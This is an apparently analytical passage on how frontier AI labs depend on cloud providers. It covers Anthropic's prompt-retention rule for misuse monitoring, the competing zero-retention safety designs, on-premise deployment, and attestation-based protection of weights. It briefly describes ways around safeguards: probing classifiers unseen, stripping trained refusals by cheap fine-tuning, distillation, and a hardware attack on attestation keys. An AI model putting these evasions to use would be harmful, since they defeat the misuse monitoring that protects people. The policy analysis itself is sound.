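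The most concrete remedy is the EU's Data Act, whose rules on switching have applied since September 2025. A cloud provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and must then normally complete the move within 30 days. Providers may charge only their costs for switching until 12 January 2027, after which the act forbids switching charges.

Such rules would help a lab whose customers need to leave one cloud. A German insurer that lost Claude on Bedrock could move its records to Google more cheaply, or sign up with Anthropic directly without paying Amazon to release its data. In the worked example, the 70% would rise, and *d* might rise with it. But three months is still a long time to go without a model that handles daily work, and the act does not require any other cloud to sell Claude.

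None of these measures was designed to deal with political pressure. A rule against favouring one's own models might stop Amazon from removing Claude to help its own products, but Amazon could say it was acting on a security warning from the government. The competition authority would then have to decide whether the warning was genuine, which is outside its usual role.

The Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where handing it over would break EU or national law. That could limit what an American cloud company tells the US government about a European customer, but it would not stop the company from withdrawing a model at the US government's request.

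## Models on customers' own hardware, and published weights

A lab that sells through cloud platforms relies on other companies to run its model or rent it computers, no matter how many platforms it uses. It can avoid this by letting customers run the model themselves. In an on-premise deployment, the model runs on hardware the customer controls, with or without an internet connection. The lab can go further and publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model without the lab. Both arrangements weaken a cloud company's power over the lab, but they also limit what the lab can see and correct.

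| | Lab's own service | Cloud marketplace | On-premise deployment | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see prompts | The lab, within limits set by contract | The operator, and the lab if the terms require sharing | The customer | Whoever runs the model |
| Who can suspend a user | The lab | The cloud company, and the lab if it is the seller | The customer | Whoever runs the model |
| Who can update safeguards | The lab, for everyone at once | The lab, through the cloud company if that company runs the model | The vendor writes the update and the customer installs it | Anyone, for their own copy |
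| Who can cut off supply | The lab or its host | The lab or the cloud company | The vendor, by refusing updates or renewals | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

An order to the lab, like the one against Fable, can stop the first two arrangements within hours. It would affect an on-premise model only when the customer next needed something from the lab, and it would not affect downloaded open weights.

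### Why Anthropic keeps Fable's prompts for 30 days

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them. The rule covers every Fable and Mythos model released since June 2026, on Anthropic's own services and on all three big clouds, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Customers' existing agreements still govern older Claude models.

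Anthropic says it needs the data because serious misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts. Suppose a thief gets an insurance employee's log-in and asks Claude to explain how the insurer's network is laid out in one session, to check some code for weaknesses in another, and to write a script that copies files in a third. An employee might ask for any of these. A program that checks each request and then discards it would probably miss the theft, while one that can compare the sessions is much more likely to detect it.

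The rule overrode earlier zero data retention agreements, in which Anthropic had promised to keep nothing after answering a request. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* adds that Anthropic logs any access to the data by its staff and does not train models on it.

This was awkward for customers who had chosen Amazon Bedrock to keep their data with Amazon. Bedrock customers can use Fable only if their data retention setting lets Amazon share their prompts with Anthropic. If an account is set to keep nothing, AWS blocks requests to Fable and returns an error. InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had allowed sharing for their whole account to restore the old setting once the export order had taken Fable off sale.

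All three clouds therefore applied a lab's monitoring rule to their own customers, even though the rule made the model harder to sell. In 2023, Microsoft sold OpenAI's models to the military without OpenAI's usage policy. The cases differ partly because Anthropic is the seller of Claude, and partly because the clouds wanted to offer a model that customers could easily buy elsewhere.

### Monitoring without keeping the data

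Many banks, hospitals and law firms had promised clients that outside companies would not store their data, so they could not adopt Fable. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentioned the data retention requirement as one of several possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, along with some unpopular Claude models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. Nobody has published an estimate of how many sales Anthropic lost because of the requirement.

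On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's data-logging rule. The customer keeps its prompts in storage that it controls, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find something, OpenAI learns only the kind of activity and its severity, and can decide whether to act. A customer who objects can show OpenAI the evidence. The one exception in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) is that staff still review images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI also reserves the right to exclude particular models from zero retention.

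About two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases from the autumn. The customer stores the data in its own cloud account under its encryption keys, and Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of that data. Warnings go to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the prompts. Anthropic designed the system with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

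The headline of Willing's article overstates the change. Thirty-day retention is still the default. The customers who can already use Fable with zero retention have a temporary exemption for internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw that exemption. Anthropic's usage policy still applies to these customers, as do the classifiers that check each request as it arrives.

The two designs differ most when the customer is the one misusing the model. If a company's managers decided to use Claude to break into a competitor's network, Anthropic's system would send the warning to that company. Anthropic did not make clear in its announcement whether it would also receive a signal it could act on. OpenAI would receive such a signal and could suspend the account, but it would have to judge the case from a category and a severity rating. Either design should work well against a thief with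 a stolen log-in, because the customer would want to know about the misuse.

Anthropic changed this part of its safety policy less than three months after introducing it, apparently under pressure from customers and a competitor. There is no public evidence that a cloud company threatened to stop selling Fable over the rule. Anthropic would have faced the same complaints from banks if it had sold only through its own website. Still, the new design gives cloud companies a larger part in Anthropic's safety monitoring, because the logs used for that monitoring can now be kept in storage rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

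### What customers can install

Google offers its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's own building. It comes in a connected version and an air-gapped one, which has no link to outside networks. The system ranges from one server to hundreds of racks. Google Cloud describes it as fully managed, so the customer is buying a Google service along with the machines.

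In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale began offering Gemini on a single air-gapped server that Dell makes and Google certifies. The server has eight Nvidia GPUs, the chips that run most large models, according to *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). Customers can also use Gemini on private systems in Cirrascale's data centres (StorageNewsletter, *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud*, 2026).

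The French lab Mistral and the Canadian lab Cohere built much of their business on private deployment, in which a customer runs a model on its own servers or in a private area rented from a cloud company. Mistral said in May 2025 that customers could host its Medium 3 model on as few as four GPUs, and Cohere had designed its Command A model to run on two.

OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025. The larger one runs on a single powerful GPU, and the smaller one needs about as much memory as a good laptop has. Both are less capable than OpenAI's frontier models, whose weights it does not publish. OpenAI has also installed a reasoning model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but that was a special arrangement with a government laboratory, and an insurer could not order the same.

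When Google announced its on-premise plans in 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supported on-premise use of their latest models, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. Anthropic still lists only its apps, its developer platform and the three clouds as places to get Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. The closest thing to an on-premise Claude has been the version on the Pentagon's classified networks, which Anthropic could not see, change or switch off.

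| Product | What still depends on a hyperscaler |
|---|---|
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Google's software, approval of the hardware, and contract |
| Mistral's and Cohere's models on the customer's servers | Nothing |
| The same models in a rented private cloud | The computers |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, downloaded | Nothing |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss on Bedrock | The computers and the sales contract |
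| Claude Fable 5.2 | Most of the computers, and the contract or bill if the customer buys through a marketplace |

Gemini is unusual because Google is both the lab and the cloud company, so no other cloud company can veto Google's safety policy for this product. However, a customer who wants to be independent of American cloud companies gains much less from Gemini than from Mistral.

### Releasing weights only to verified hardware

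A lab that hands its weights to a customer needs some way to stop the customer from copying them. Google protects Gemini's weights and customers' prompts with confidential virtual machines and remote attestation (Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation*). A confidential virtual machine keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the server's administrator cannot read it. Remote attestation lets a chip prove to a distant computer what software it is running. Products differ in the details, but the method generally works like this:

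1. The vendor encrypts the weights with a secret key, *K*, and sends the encrypted file to the customer. The customer can copy the file but cannot use it.
2. The vendor's key server sends the customer's machine a random number, *n*, which it has never used before.
3. The machine's processor calculates a fingerprint, *m*, of the software it has loaded. Changing any part of that software changes the fingerprint.
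4. The protected software creates a pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key, *p*, to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in protected memory, can decrypt it.
5. The processor signs *m*, *n* and *p* together, using a signing key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
6. The key server checks the signature and the licence. If everything is in order, it encrypts *K* with *p* and sends it. The protected software decrypts *K*, then the weights.

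The rule that the key server applies is:

Send Encrypt(*p*, *K*) only if the signature is genuine, *n* is the number just sent, *m* is on the approved list, and today's date ≤ the licence's expiry date

The random number stops a customer from replaying an old, valid answer. The GPUs need similar protection, because they hold the decrypted weights in memory while the model runs.

This method can protect safeguards as well as weights. If the vendor includes a safety classifier in the approved software, a customer who removes the classifier changes the fingerprint and does not get the key. A lab could therefore make sure that its classifier checks every prompt without the lab seeing any of them.

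The vendor can also make the licence expire by requiring the machine to fetch the key again at regular intervals. With a 30-day interval, a customer cut off on a random day can keep running the model for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. An air-gapped machine cannot contact the vendor, so someone has to bring it a signed renewal file on a disk. The machine also needs a clock that the customer cannot turn back. Cirrascale's Gemini server loses the model when someone cuts the power, which is a cruder protection.

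A short licence gives the vendor more control and the customer less secure access. A hospital in Leeds with a 90-day licence to run Fable on its own hardware might have kept using it throughout the 18 days of the export order, whereas one with a daily licence would have lost it almost as soon as everyone else. On-premise deployment takes away a cloud company's power to cut customers off, and an expiring licence gives some of that power to the lab.

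### Misuse, physical attacks and stolen weights

Attestation shows which software is running but not what the customer uses it for. An agency could paste a million people's messages into an approved, unmodified model. It could also try thousands of ways around the classifier without anyone noticing, whereas a lab might spot such attempts on its own service. A competitor could record the model's answers in bulk and use them to train an imitation, a technique called distillation.

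If someone finds a weakness in the safeguards, the lab has to get a new version to every customer. Anthropic could add its new classifier to Fable everywhere before putting the model back on sale. A customer with an air-gapped deployment would have to fetch and install the update, and might want to test it for weeks first. The vendor can force customers to update by refusing to renew licences for the old version, but this risks shutting down a customer who is merely slow.

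Whoever owns the hardware can also attack it. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to monitor the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can make an ordinary computer look like a protected one, and a key server that accepts the signature would send it *K*. Chipmakers generally do not promise protection against physical tampering. This exclusion is reasonable for a guarded cloud data centre but a serious limitation when the possible thief keeps the server on its own premises.

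Two early leaks happened without any attack on hardware. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and the weights were circulating publicly within about a week. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of a Mistral model. Neither set of weights had the protection described above, which would have made a casual leak much harder.

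A lab with many on-premise customers also has more places to guard. If each of *n* sites has an independent chance *p* of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the weights have a 1% chance of being stolen at each site, the chance of at least one theft is 1% with one site, about 10% with ten and about 63% with a hundred. The 1% is only for illustration, and the calculation treats the sites as independent, though a flaw in a chip they share could expose them all at once. Each added site makes the worst case more likely because a thief needs only one copy of the weights, whereas in the earlier revenue example, adding a platform that would refuse a demand made the worst case milder.

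A thief could remove many of the model's safeguards, and the lab could never suspend or update the stolen copy. The theft of an ordinary office assistant would be mostly a commercial loss, but the theft of a model as good at hacking as Mythos would defeat the purpose of approving each customer.

### Publishing the weights

When a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. A cloud company can still refuse to host the model, and a website can delete the download, but neither they nor the lab can stop people who already have copies from running them and passing them on.

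A lab can attach a usage policy to published weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but it cannot tell who breaks the policy. Unlike a Bedrock customer, someone who breaks it on their own computer is not accountable to a seller.

Trained refusals offer some protection, but a user can remove them by training the model a little more. In 2023, researchers did this to one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Before releasing the larger gpt-oss model, OpenAI trained a deliberately harmful version to test whether an attacker could make the model highly dangerous in biology or hacking. It concluded that its version had not reached that level.

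That test is the right kind of safeguard for open weights, because release is the last decision the lab fully controls. A lab that sells access can start with strict rules and relax them later, or correct a mistake, but a lab that publishes weights must predict how people will use them for years to come, including with methods nobody has invented yet.

A lab may not be entirely free to decide which models' weights to publish, since OpenAI had to agree with Microsoft on which models it could publish. A hyperscaler can therefore influence a lab's policy on open weights before publication but has almost no influence afterwards.

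### The International Criminal Court leaves Microsoft

Customers also want to be harder to cut off. The International Criminal Court began replacing its American office software after the US imposed sanctions on court officials. The court wanted much the same protection that on-premise models and open weights offer AI customers.

The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was temporarily locked out of his Microsoft account in May 2025, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025). Microsoft has denied ever suspending its services to the court, according to Particle.news' *International Criminal Court to Replace Microsoft Office With European Open-Source Suite OpenDesk*. Both claims could be true if Microsoft cut off Khan but not the court, but the public evidence does not establish who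 blocked his access or why.

The International Criminal Court decided to move about 1,800 workstations to openDesk, an open-source office suite run by a German government centre. By September 2026 the court had stopped using Microsoft's software, and the United States had sanctioned 13 of its staff (Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*). The court also made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, and paid staff months in advance in case sanctions disrupted its payroll.

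The court's draft 2027 budget set aside more than €1 million to keep its computer systems running, including the move away from American suppliers, and €140,000 for consultants. Member states also let it draw on a €10 million contingency fund, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). The €1 million comes to about €560 per workstation, which is a poor estimate of the migration's cost because it includes other work and excludes spending before 2027.

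The court had had budget problems for years. Herman von Hebel, its former registrar, told JusticeInfo that member states' insistence on "zero growth" in the budget had harmed its IT security. An institution that has put off spending on IT security will find it hard to leave a supplier quickly.

Replacing Microsoft did not end the International Criminal Court's exposure to US sanctions. In September, ProcoliX, a Dutch company that supplied the court with cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts because it feared US sanctions (CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026)). A European supplier may be able to refuse an informal request from the US government but still be unable to risk losing its bank or its American suppliers.

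On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court itself and issued a licence for telecommunications and enterprise software. The licence is listed in *Settlement Agreement between the U.S. Department of the Treasury's Office of Foreign* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. It lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's software and has no end date, according to *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a summary of a Dutch newspaper report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

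The court might therefore have been able to keep using Microsoft. But it could not have known this in 2025, and the US government can presumably withdraw the licence it granted. Whatever the US government decides, the court can keep running its new software, provided it has machines, staff and a willing host for anything it does not host itself.

A customer that moves to an open-weight model gains the same kind of security and takes on the same kinds of work. It must buy GPUs, hire people to run them, and install its own safeguards. It may also have to accept a less capable model, since Fable is not open-weight. The move could well be worthwhile for a court that mainly needs to search and translate documents.

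### Can a lab enforce its rules without seeing the model's use?

A lab that sells on-premise models can prohibit uses such as mass surveillance without worrying that Amazon will delist it. But if a customer starts such surveillance, the lab may never find out, in which case it can't enforce its policy.

Some customers see this as an advantage. On-premise deployment largely addresses the Pentagon's fear that a supplier could alter a model already in use, because the customer decides when to install an update. It would also have prevented Microsoft from switching off the services an Israeli military unit was using in 2025.

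A rule that a lab cannot enforce is still somewhat useful. Many businesses obey their contracts because their lawyers insist on it, and a signed rule helps employees who want to object. The rule is weakest against the customers who worry the lab most, those willing to break it and able to hide it.

The contract could let the lab, or an outside inspector whom both sides trust, audit the customer's logs once a year. If the protected software includes in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous one, an inspector who already holds a recent fingerprint can detect deletions. Audits can deter a customer who cares about money. If breaking the rule is worth $1 million to the customer and the inspector has a 10% chance of noticing, the penalty must exceed $10 million. But an intelligence agency is unlikely to open its logs to an AI company, and an audit can only discover harm after it has happened.

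Local monitoring is quicker. The lab could require its classifier to run on the customer's machine, use attestation to check that it does, and receive only a category and severity rating, as in OpenAI's design. This is probably the best compromise for a bank or a hospital. Sending the ratings still requires a connection, so an air-gapped customer would have to deliver them itself. Even then, the lab's strongest response may be to refuse the next renewal.

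A lab can also sell only to customers it has vetted. This makes sense when the customers are few and their work is narrow, such as a national laboratory or a company that repairs security flaws. Through vetting, the lab learns who the customer is on the day it signs, but a company's management or a government can change later. Approving buyers one by one also makes officials more likely to take an interest in the list, as they did when Anthropic added about 50 organisations to Project Glasswing.
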